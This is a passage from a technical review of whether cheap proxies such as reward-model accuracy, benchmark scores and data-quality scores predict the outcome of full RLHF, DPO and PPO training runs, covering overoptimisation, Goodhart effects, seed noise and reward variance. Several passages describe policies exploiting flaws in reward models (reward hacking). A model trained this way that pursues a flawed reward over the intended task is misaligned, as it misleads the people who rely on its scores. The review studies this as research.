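Advocates of proxies accept the hump but argue that outcomes are still predictable. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and successfully predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Their coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so a team could estimate the peak for a size it had not tried.

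Optimising an imperfect proxy need not make true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a reward that is wrong by the same constant for every response. This reward still ranks the responses perfectly, so optimising it does no harm. The same paper cites a 2025 theoretical analysis in which true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, summarises that analysis more pessimistically, describing a rise followed by a decline as inevitable for a broad class of methods.

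A team can also stop early or make the reward model harder to exploit. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that a tenfold increase in the KL penalty lowered the reward model's score and raised the win rate. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that the penalty only acted like early stopping, since stopping before the win rate declines also leaves it higher at the end.

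A more thorough remedy is to collect new preferences on the trained policy's responses, refit the reward model and train again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, repeating nearly every variant with eight seeds. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, most of the gains came in the first three, and a little overoptimisation remained at the end. This helps with training a model, but less with choosing a recipe using little compute, because the team must train a policy before it can collect the new responses.

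### The top score is often an error

The adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target goes by the name of Goodhart's law. In the form called regressional, the cause is plain noise. Suppose a recipe's proxy score is its true quality X plus an independent error Z that averages zero. If both are normally distributed, the expected quality of a recipe with a given score is

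average quality + (score − average score) × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 2 points, on average half of a score's distance from the mean reflects quality. The best of ten proxy scores will on average lie 4.4 points above the mean, but its recipe will be only 2.2 points better than average. A team that takes the winning score at face value will overestimate the recipe, but it will still have made the best available choice, because expected quality always rises with the score. The advocates' formula for the expected gain, r × mₙ, already includes this shrinkage.

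Regressional error therefore can't explain why the curves above eventually fall, as Gao and colleagues point out. They attribute most of the fall to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which the relation between proxy and quality no longer holds outside the range where the team observed it. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data but worse beyond some length not found in that data.

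*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the model produces them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward combines true acceptability with a spurious score, which is so large for the third response that it gets the highest reward. In ordinary samples the reward looks informative because the third response rarely appears. Average acceptability is 0.74 for a single sample and rises to 0.84 with best-of-N sampling at N = 4, which selects the highest-reward response out of four. With N = 100, the third response appears in 87% of batches and is selected each time, so the average drops to 0.47.

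Sceptics expect that choosing training recipes by proxy score will favour recipes with defects that inflate the score. Suppose a proxy correlates at 0.7 with quality among ordinary recipes, but 2% of recipes have a defect unrelated to quality, such as training examples copied from the proxy's test questions. Suppose also that this defect raises the proxy score so much that a defective recipe ranks first whenever one is among the candidates.

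| Recipes tested | Chance that a defective one wins | Expected gain with the defect | Expected gain under the normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.89 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.56 | 1.76 |

Gains are measured in standard deviations of quality. Testing more recipes always helps under the normal model, but in this example, where some recipes are defective, testing a hundred yields a smaller gain than testing ten. A pilot study of ten full runs on randomly chosen recipes would probably give no warning, because 82% of the time it would include no defective recipe and would show a healthy correlation between the proxy and the full-run results.

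The mathematical version of this worry concerns heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) assumes that the proxy's error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. Under these assumptions, as the required proxy score rises, the average quality of the responses that meet it falls back to the average for all responses. A very high score then almost always results from one huge error, so it is almost no evidence of quality. If the tails are light enough, average quality keeps rising with the required score. The payoff formula looks so favourable to long lists of candidates because it uses the normal distribution, which is light-tailed.

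The best reply from advocates of proxies also comes from Kwa and colleagues, who found that the reward models they examined looked light-tailed. One model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, and an automated search for inputs with extreme rewards found little that a policy could easily exploit. Aouad and colleagues obtained a good fit with a theory that treats optimisation as a choice among normally distributed candidates, which also suggests light tails. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality. Both experiments also concern the scores of single responses, so they don't show how a proxy's errors are distributed across recipes. A defect that affects one recipe in fifty would more likely than not be absent from a study of 9, 17 or 25 recipes.

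Shortlisting offers better protection. If a team tests the hundred recipes above and trains the top five in full, 95% of the time at least one of the five will be free of the defect, and the full runs will expose any that have it.

### Full runs are noisy too

A team can only check its proxy against final scores, which vary between runs of the same recipe. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, saw no gain in accuracy, and built five more training datasets in search of one. They eventually retrained a single SFT recipe three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every difference they had been interpreting between datasets and methods was smaller than that 7.7-point range.

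They then calculated how many seeds per recipe a reliable comparison would take. With a standard deviation of σ between seeds and a true difference of Δ, the number is about

2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

for a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Their σ was 4.4 points, so their largest effect, 6.3 points, needed about 11 full runs per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points needed about 40. They could afford neither. Three runs pin down σ poorly, however. If scores are normally distributed, the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 28 points. The low run also looks more like an occasional breakdown than ordinary scatter, since that model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the other two.

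Other recent measurements are much calmer. In reinforcement learning on code, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations between seeds of at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) averages accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks and 32 answers per problem, and finds 0.4 to 0.6 points. Its new method beat GRPO by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points in three pairs of 7-billion-parameter runs with matching seeds, which is convincing. *QLPO* (2026) has similar noise, but its accuracy gains over GRPO are only 0.3 and 0.4 points, too small to tell from chance. (Its much shorter responses are beyond doubt.)

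The noise also depends on the training recipe. In *PRIOR* (2026), two SFT starting points went through identical GRPO training, and the standard deviation between seeds was 0.19 points for one and 1.08 for the other. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found 0.22 points for one DPO variant and more than 1.7 for two others. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured values instead of skill, and adding a DPO stage before GRPO roughly halved the variation between seeds on two of its models. A team therefore can't assume that a noise figure from someone else's experiment will hold for its own.

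Testing a finished model adds more noise. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics benchmarks, changing only the sampling seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on two competition sets of 30 and 40 problems, where one problem changes the score by about 3 points. Moving a model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points. Switching evaluation software usually had a smaller effect, but it lowered one model's score from 22.2 to 17.7.

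This noise sets a ceiling on how well any proxy can appear to work. Let V be the variance of true quality among the recipes and E the variance of the noise in their final scores. Even a proxy that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with the final scores at only

√[V / (V + E)]

For example, Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models that various groups had trained by reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the models' average scores over ten evaluations ranged from 24.4 to 37.0, with a variance of 17.3. A single evaluation had a noise variance of 30.2, which averaging over ten evaluations reduces to 3.0. Subtracting this from 17.3 gives a true variance V of about 14.3. The table shows the resulting ceilings for AIME 2024 and for the larger MATH500 benchmark, on which each model had three evaluations.

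| Benchmark | Problems | V | E for one evaluation | Ceiling with one evaluation | Ceiling with averaged evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 14.3 | 30.2 | 0.57 | 0.91 (ten) |
| MATH500 | 500 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.92 (three) |

A perfect proxy would thus show a correlation of only 0.57 when checked against single AIME scores. These ceilings are still too high, because each model comes from one training run, so V includes chance variation from training. If AIME scores varied across retrainings of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 2 points, the two AIME ceilings would drop to 0.48 and 0.77.

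Sceptics take this as a reason to do more full runs, with several seeds for each recipe. But the calculation also weakens their case, because a full run scored by a single AIME evaluation is itself only a proxy for the recipe's quality. Its correlation with that quality is at most 0.57, which a test that takes little compute could well match.

Much of the evaluation noise is easy to remove. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides it into two kinds, one from variation in a model's answers to the same question and one from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the first kind, and comparing two models question by question reduces the second. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an ordinary comparison can only detect differences of at least about 11 points, while a comparison that uses both methods can detect differences of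 2 to 4 points.

Neither method reduces the variation between training runs, which can be measured directly only by training again. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which deals with pretraining, proposes a substitute that takes less compute: the spread of scores among the last few checkpoints of a single run. In alignment training, this could miss the kind of failure that Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw, because a run that settles 8 points too low may still have similar scores across its last checkpoints.

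## Does a reward model's test accuracy predict the model trained with it?

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it orders responses. Best-of-N sampling also uses only the order, and so does DPO when a reward model picks the training pairs. PPO and similar reinforcement learning algorithms also use the size of the rewards. In experiments so far, accuracy has predicted the results of best-of-N and DPO fairly well, but it has not reliably predicted the results of reinforcement learning.

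### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues were the first to compare tests of reward models directly with people's votes on the models trained with them. All nine DPO runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Each reward model ranked the same sets of 16 responses. The top-ranked response in each set became the preferred one for training, and the rejected one came from a random position in the ranking, which was the same for every reward model. The runs therefore differed only in how the reward models ranked the responses.

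Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes. The model that all nine trained models started from scored 1178. Four of the trained models scored between 1200 and 1216, one scored 1189, and four scored between 1172 and 1176, so four of the nine reward models brought no visible gain. The best model led the worst by 44 points. On the Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so the best model would win about 56% of votes against the worst.

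The best proxy was accuracy on 16,038 earlier Arena votes, which had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the final Arena scores. With nine models, Fisher's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Noise in the votes matters little, since a perfect proxy would still reach a correlation of about 0.96. Noise between training runs could matter more, but nobody knows how much, because each reward model was used in only one run.

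The 0.77 is also one of more than seventy correlations that the researchers computed on the same nine models. A proxy that was pure noise would reach 0.77 less than 1% of the time, but the best of twenty independent noise proxies would reach it about 14% of the time. The concern is moderate here because accuracy was the standard measure before the experiment, and so the natural one to name in advance.

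A bigger reservation is that the conditions favoured the proxy. The test votes, the final votes and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts all came from Chatbot Arena. The two Athene reward models, which four of the paper's authors had helped to build, came first and second both in accuracy and in the final vote. Choosing by accuracy would have given zero regret here, but a team relying on that result would need a test that matched its own users as closely.

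A less closely matched test was a worse predictor of the Arena scores. Frick and colleagues also tested the reward models on the same choices between correct and incorrect answers that they had given to language-model judges. The reward models' average accuracies have a Pearson correlation of about 0.60 with the Arena scores and a rank correlation of only 0.44. InternLM2-20B was third of nine on this test and tied for seventh in the vote, while the smaller InternLM2-7B was eighth on the test and third in the vote.

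The researchers also had each reward model rank 20 well-known chat models and compared the result with a public ranking. How well the two rankings agreed had almost no correlation with the outcome of training. They suggest that this measure is too coarse because it adds up thousands of judgments before comparing anything. Another, simpler reason may be that the reward model was used only to choose among 16 answers from the same model in these DPO runs, and knowing that one chat model generally writes better answers than another doesn't help with that.

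The other surprise was that scores on RewardBench, the older benchmark from which the researchers had picked their high-scoring candidates, correlated negatively with the Arena scores. A narrow range of scores pushes a correlation towards zero, and with nine models chance can easily make it negative. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found some sign of this when they compared RewardBench scores with scores on their own successor test. The two agreed less well for other developers' reward models than for those they had trained themselves.

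A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the outcome slightly better than its average score did, with a correlation of 0.80 at best, compared with 0.77. Frick and colleagues reason that training can exploit a weakness in any single domain. The idea is plausible, but such a small difference on nine data points is no evidence for it.

### Seventeen reward models under PPO

Malik and colleagues first checked RewardBench 2 against best-of-N sampling. The SFT checkpoint of Tulu 3 8B wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected one response per prompt. The quality of the selected responses had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score (95% interval 0.82 to 0.91). The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak model because stronger ones got so many of their 16 responses right that the selection made little difference.

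They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before PPO it had an average benchmark score of 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Score with best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but with flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
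| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

(The average scores for best-of-16 and PPO come from different sets of benchmarks, so only comparisons within a column make sense.)

In the top row, the RewardBench 2 scores span almost 19 points, while the PPO results span 1.2. Any reward model above a modest standard gave about the same result. However, the researchers tried several settings and reported the best checkpoint of each run, so the results would not show whether a reward model ruined its policy late in training. A team that trains for a fixed number of steps might see larger differences.

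The benchmark's main failure is in the bottom row, where the three reward models with the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16 barely improved the policy with PPO. They were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same pretrained ancestor as Tulu 3 8B and differs only in its alignment training. One comparison isolates the effect of the starting model by using the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes for both. The reward model built on Tulu scored 68.0 on RewardBench 2 and led to a policy score of 60.4 after PPO. Two built on Llama Instruct scored 72.6 and 72.1 on RewardBench 2 and led to policy scores of 54.5 and 55.8.

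Across all 17 runs, the rank correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is −0.04, calculated from the published figures. Pearson's correlation is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the run that used the worst reward model, which had flipped preferences and produced a policy that scored 38.0. Picking the reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score would have given a PPO result of 54.5 when 60.7 was available, a regret of 6.2 points. A random pick would have had an average regret of 3.6 points.

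Malik and colleagues ran the same 17 reward models through four other test sets and saw the same pattern as with RewardBench 2. One of the four was the human-preference test that had reached 0.77 in the DPO experiment. Its rank correlation with the PPO results is 0.18.

Nobody has established why the mismatch lowers scores so much. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank responses from their own model family slightly higher than other reward models do. This shows that model family affects rewards, but it doesn't explain a loss of five points. Model family also doesn't explain the Arena results, where a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B ranked sixth of nine, behind one from the unrelated InternLM2 family, although those runs used DPO.

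They advise teams to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own SFT model, instead of downloading the reward model. The Tulu and Llama comparison supports this. If a team follows the advice, the benchmark can be used to screen out bad reward models. Among the 12 reward models with matching ancestry and prompts, the rank correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.44. This positive correlation comes entirely from the benchmark separating the three models with flipped preferences from the other nine. Among those nine, the correlation is −0.33, but the differences between the models are small enough to be chance.

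### Best-of-N as a stand-in for reinforcement learning

A team could try best-of-N before PPO, because it takes little compute and also searches for responses with high rewards. In the 17 runs above, the rank correlation between the best-of-16 score and the PPO result is only 0.14. It is 0.54 among the 12 runs with matching ancestry and prompts, and zero among the nine sound runs.

Wen and colleagues studied the same question in a more controlled setting. They trained ten reward models from one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each, and then optimised a policy against each reward model. Each reward model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies for it. For each pair, the researchers divided the gain in true reward from training on the proxy by the gain from training on the true reward itself, and compared this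 ratio with the proxy's accuracy.

The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. The researchers also ranked the policy trained with the most accurate reward model among the nine, and averaged the reciprocal of that rank. The average would be 1 if the most accurate reward model always produced the best policy, and 0.31 if the reward model were chosen at random. It was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. These figures are better than those in the 17-run experiment, as expected when all the reward models share an ancestor and differ only in label noise. They are also less certain than a sample of 90 pairs would suggest, because the pairs all come from ten reward models and ten policies.

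Even here, reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies. A little mathematics shows why this is informative. Suppose that a reward is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and let s be the share of the reward's variance that comes from quality. Then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

Accuracy is 75% when s is 0.5 and about 90% when s is 0.9. If errors were pure noise of this kind, two reward models with equal accuracy would have the same s, and policies trained against them would keep the same fraction of their apparent gains. In the experiment, some pairs of reward models had nearly the same accuracy, yet the true reward kept rising with one and rose then fell with the other. Their errors must therefore have differed in kind as well as amount.

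Wen and colleagues also looked for a better test. Ranking five responses to each prompt instead of two raised the correlation with PPO results from 0.64 to as much as 0.69. The most informative comparisons were between middling and poor responses for best-of-N, and between very good and middling responses for PPO. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy further towards very good responses, so the reward model's errors about those responses affect it more.

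A reward model's accuracy on prompts from one domain predicted best-of-N results in that domain, but not PPO results. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics and at only 0.15 with PPO results. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so what it learns in one domain can alter its behaviour in another.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give a direct example of reward models that produce similar results in best-of-N but different results under PPO in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They trained three reward models on a dataset in which several people had judged each pair of responses. One learned from the proportion of annotators who preferred each response, another learned from the majority vote alone, and the third also estimated how uncertain each reward was. They used a larger reward model as the ground truth.

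All three reward models did about equally well in best-of-N. Under PPO, true reward held up for the one trained on proportions but soon began to fall for the other two. RewardBench accuracy would not have predicted this, since the model trained on proportions scored lowest (71.7%, against 75.9% for majority votes and 73.2% for the version with uncertainty). On the human-preference test from the Arena study, it scored highest (59.3%, against 57.1% and 57.7%). This is only weak evidence in favour of the Arena test, because it comes from three reward models and one 1-billion-parameter policy.

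Fang and colleagues also found that training on proportions produces smaller gaps between rewards, because the reward model learns that people disagree. The size of these gaps affects PPO but not best-of-N, so in PPO an overconfident reward model may change the policy too much despite the KL penalty.

### The size of the gaps

The RLHF objective, with its price β on KL divergence, shows how much the gaps matter. For two responses to the same prompt, the policy that maximises it has odds of

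reference odds × exp(reward gap / β)

Malik and colleagues used a β of 0.05, at which a reward gap of 0.02 multiplies the odds of the better response by 1.5 and a gap of 0.2 multiplies them by 55. Two reward models could therefore order every pair of responses identically, and so have the same accuracy, even if training with one hardly changed the policy and training with the other made it give the better response nearly every time.

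Gaps also determine how fast the policy learns. PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average and lower the probability of those that score below it. In the simplest model, each response has its own adjustable score, and the probabilities depend on these scores. The push on the score of response y at any moment is

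push = P(y) × [r(y) − V]

where P(y) is the current probability of y, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward on that prompt.

Suppose that a policy gives three responses with equal probability, and that A is truly better than B, which is better than C. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, which is the correct order. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, which swaps B and C. The average rewards are 0.50 and 0.37, and the initial policy gradients on A's logit are 0.007 and 0.21. The policy therefore starts learning to prefer A about 30 times as fast with the second reward model, despite its ranking error.

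Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that policy-gradient training is slow when reward variance is low, however accurate the reward model is. Reward variance is the variance of the rewards that a reward model gives to one policy's responses to the same prompt. In the simple model above, low variance slows training because the average reward rises at a rate equal to the sum of the squared pushes, which can never exceed the variance.

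Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. The same reward model may give widely different rewards to one policy's varied responses and nearly equal rewards to another policy's more uniform ones. No fixed set of test responses can show this, which is one reason a benchmark score may predict training results for one policy but not for another.

A team can widen the gaps between rewards by multiplying all the rewards by a constant. Many training programs do something similar by dividing the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. Rescaling helps if the gaps are too small everywhere, but not if the reward model separates responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others, because it scales all the rewards in a batch by the same factor.

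### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

High variance at the start doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines how individual errors in the reward affect policy-gradient training, and shows that a policy can learn faster from a faulty reward than from the true one. The example below, simplified from the paper, has one good, one mediocre and one bad response. The faulty reward gives the mediocre response the same score as the bad one.

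| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Push from true reward | Faulty reward | Push from faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5% | 1 | +0.032 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 70% | 0.8 | +0.308 | −1 | −0.070 |
| Bad | 25% | −1 | −0.340 | −1 | −0.025 |

Under the true reward, the average is 0.36, and both the good and the mediocre response score above it. The good one scores higher, but the policy produces the mediocre one 14 times as often, so training pushes up the mediocre response's probability almost ten times as strongly. As the mediocre response becomes more likely, the good one's probability falls from 5% to about 1%. By then the policy gives the mediocre response almost every time, and its average reward is close to 0.8. Its responses now rarely score far from that average, so progress nearly stops.

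The faulty reward lowers the average to −0.9, and only the good response scores above that. In a numerical solution of these equations, the good response reaches a probability of 50% after about 8 units of training time with the faulty reward and more than 400 with the true reward. The faulty reward is less accurate because it doesn't rank the mediocre response above the bad one. Its variance also starts lower, at 0.19 against 0.62, but the true reward's variance falls to about 0.01 as the policy settles on the mediocre response.

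Shang and colleagues sort errors by their effect on the policy:

- An error is harmful if it gives a bad response the highest reward, since training then leads to that response. It can also be harmful to give a common bad response a middling reward, because the policy may stall there just as it stalled on the mediocre response above.
- An error is usually benign if the response still scores below the policy's average, because training makes that response rarer anyway. Errors on responses that the policy almost never gives are also benign, since P(y) multiplies the push.
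- An error is beneficial if it lowers the reward of a common, mediocre response and so keeps the policy from settling on it.

The classification has limits. The theorem assumes that each response has its own separate score, whereas in a real model the scores of similar responses rise and fall together. Shang and colleagues show that if the mediocre response closely resembles the good one, learning it may help the policy reach the good one, so giving it a low reward could do harm. The guaranteed advantage is also smaller than the example suggests. They prove that if the good response starts with probability p, the time needed grows at least as fast as (1/p)^(14/13) under the true reward and no faster than 1/p under the faulty one. Making the good response a thousand times rarer therefore increases the guaranteed ratio of these times by a factor of only 1.7, though the actual ratio may be much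 larger.

Researchers observed this stalling in a real language model when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO. They added two instructions to each prompt, such as starting with a verb and beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet, and gave half a point for each instruction that a response obeyed. When one instruction was much easier than the other, the model learned only the easy one. When the reward required obeying both, the model learned both in half of the runs and neither in the rest. Other pairs of instructions gave different results, and in some of them partial credit succeeded while the stricter reward failed. Partial credit can therefore stall training, but a team can't tell from the starting probabilities alone whether it will.

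### Harm-aware accuracy

If some errors do no harm, a better test would ignore them. Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which counts a comparison as correct if

reward of the rejected response < the larger of (reward of the preferred response, policy's average reward on the prompt)

Suppose the policy's average reward on a prompt is 2.0, and the reward model gives 1.0 to the preferred response and 1.5 to the rejected one. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because the rejected response scores below the average and training will make it rarer. The researchers estimated the average by sampling ten responses per prompt from the policy. This takes little compute compared with a training run, and the same samples can be used to test every reward model.

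They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and ran every combination with three seeds. They used RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. They treated the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true rewards. For one of the four language models, they also tried another set of prompts and another source of true rewards. The table gives rank correlations with the gain in true reward, calculated from the published results.

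| Starting policy | Training prompts | True rewards from | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | UltraFeedback | ArmoRM | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | UltraFeedback | ArmoRM | −0.11 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | WildChat | ArmoRM | −0.26 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | UltraFeedback | Skywork V2 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | UltraFeedback | ArmoRM | −0.21 | −0.18 |
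| Qwen3 1.7B Base | UltraFeedback | ArmoRM | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Harm-aware accuracy predicts at least as well as ordinary accuracy in every row, but its correlation is still weak in most rows and negative in two. With 13 reward models, even the correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. The researchers also tried giving less weight to comparisons between responses that the policy seldom produces, which didn't consistently help. For Qwen3, the two accuracy measures are almost identical, probably because an untuned base model gets such low rewards that almost no rejected response scores below its average.

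Switching the source of the true rewards to Skywork V2, with the same policy and prompts, raised the correlation for ordinary accuracy from −0.11 to 0.76. But five of the 13 reward models tested were smaller models from the Skywork V2 family. They agreed with the larger model on the test comparisons, and the policies trained with them received its highest scores. The 0.76 may therefore mostly reflect similarity within the family. It also shows how much a simulated experiment depends on the reward model that supplies the true rewards, so the low correlations with ArmoRM deserve the same caution.

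The results are also mixed when measured by regret, the share of the best available gain lost by choosing a given reward model. With ArmoRM as the ground truth and UltraFeedback prompts, choosing by ordinary accuracy gives the same reward model for all four policies. Its regret is 26% for the larger Llama model, 18% for the smaller one, 16% for OLMo and 3% for Qwen3. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy gives the best reward model for both Llama models, so the regret is zero. For OLMo it gives a worse choice, with a regret of 22%, and for Qwen3 it gives the same choice as ordinary accuracy.

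Accuracy on unrelated prompts was an even worse predictor. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on the prompts of RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, it correlated negatively with the gains. The reward model with the highest official RewardBench 2 score (84.1) produced the second-smallest gain of the 13 for both OLMo and the larger Llama model, while the one with the lowest listed score (30.6) produced the second-largest for both.

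The results for one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, show why no test that ignores the policy can be reliable. It ordered 83% of the UltraFeedback comparisons correctly, the sixth-best result of the 13 reward models. Of the 13, it improved OLMo the most and the larger Llama model the least. It made both Qwen3 and the smaller Llama model worse, while none of the other 12 made either worse. A GPT judge compared the smaller Llama model's responses before and after this training, and preferred the later ones less than 1% of the time.

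## Do quality scores of the training data predict the result?

A team can score the training data itself instead of testing a reward model. It can use the scores to pick the best examples from one large pool, or to predict which of several complete datasets will give the best model. Most published tests cover picking from a pool, and they show only that one filter gave a better model than another. Far fewer check whether a score correctly ranks whole datasets.

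A score can work well for one of these tasks and poorly for the other. For example, ten thousand excellent answers to nearly the same question make a poor dataset, even though each answer's high score is accurate.

### How the scores work

The simplest score is a rating of each response by a reward model, or by a language model that grades it on a scale such as 1 to 5. A dataset's score is the average rating of its examples. In preference data, each pair also has a margin, which is the rating of the preferred response minus the rating of the rejected one.

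Other scores use the loss of the model that the team plans to train. Loss is high when the model gives a text low probability. Some methods select the examples with the highest loss, and others take the middle of the range. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) compares two losses:

IFD = loss of the answer given the question / loss of the answer alone

If an answer has a loss of 2.0 on its own and 1.2 when it follows its question, its IFD is 1.2/2.0, or 0.6. A ratio near 1 means that the question hardly helps the model predict the answer, and the method treats such examples as difficult and therefore valuable. But an answer that has nothing to do with its question also has a ratio near 1.

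Similarity scores need a few examples of the target task. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between a candidate's list and a target example's list. Gradient methods ask more directly what training on the candidate would do. If g(d) is the gradient of the loss on candidate d, and g(v) the gradient on target example v, one small training step on d changes the loss on v by about

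−learning rate × g(d) · g(v)

so the best candidates are those whose gradients point the same way as the target's.

### Selecting SFT examples from a pool

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine selection methods on 5.8 million examples collected for Tulu 2, the predecessor of Tulu 3, and on a random 200,000 of them. For each of seven benchmarks, the researchers used each method to select 10,000 examples and trained Llama 2 7B on each set. The table gives the average scores.

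| Method | Basis of selection | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | Similarity, using the internal states of the model to be trained | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS | Similarity of gradients | 44.2 | Not run (too expensive) |
| NV-Embed | Similarity of embeddings | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Balanced random | Equal numbers from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| GTR | Similarity of embeddings | 42.1 | 46.4 |
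| Plain random | Chance | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Middle loss | Loss near the middle of the range | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | Ratio of losses | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest loss | Loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |

All three loss-based methods did worse than random selection in both pools. The random scores are averages of three runs, while each of the other scores comes from a single run, so NV-Embed's half-point lead is not evidence that it works better. RDS+ led balanced random selection by 9.4 points in the large pool, which is hard to attribute to chance.

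The larger pool helped RDS+ and GTR and hurt the methods based on loss. Ten thousand examples are the top 5% of the small pool but the top 0.17% of the large one. With this stricter cutoff, the examples selected by similarity are probably closer matches to the target, while those selected by loss probably include more oddities and errors. Sceptics see the same danger in picking a recipe by its top score.

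Averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. When Ivison and colleagues had each method select one set of 326,000 examples for all seven benchmarks, IFD beat balanced random selection on AlpacaEval, a chat test (57.4 against 43.2), but scored far lower on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test (17.0 against 87.9). In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), IFD beat Deita, a method that scores quality and complexity, on a newer version of AlpacaEval but did worse on a set of reasoning problems.

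RDS+ has an advantage over random selection because its target examples resemble the test questions. Ivison and colleagues tested how much this matters by taking the target examples from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, instead. In the Tulu 2 pool, the average score fell only from 50.9 to 50.4. In the newer Tulu 3 pool, with Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 76.1 to 67.3, well below the 74.7 of balanced random selection. RDS+ is therefore better described as a measure of relevance than of quality, and with the wrong target examples it can do worse than random selection.

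Later work supports this reading. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) found that the distance between a selected subset and the target examples strongly predicts performance when examples are represented by their gradients. This is better evidence for a score than a single win over random selection, because it relates the score to the results of many subsets. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) found that its selection method beat random selection only slightly when the pool and the target came from the same dataset, where relevance varies little.

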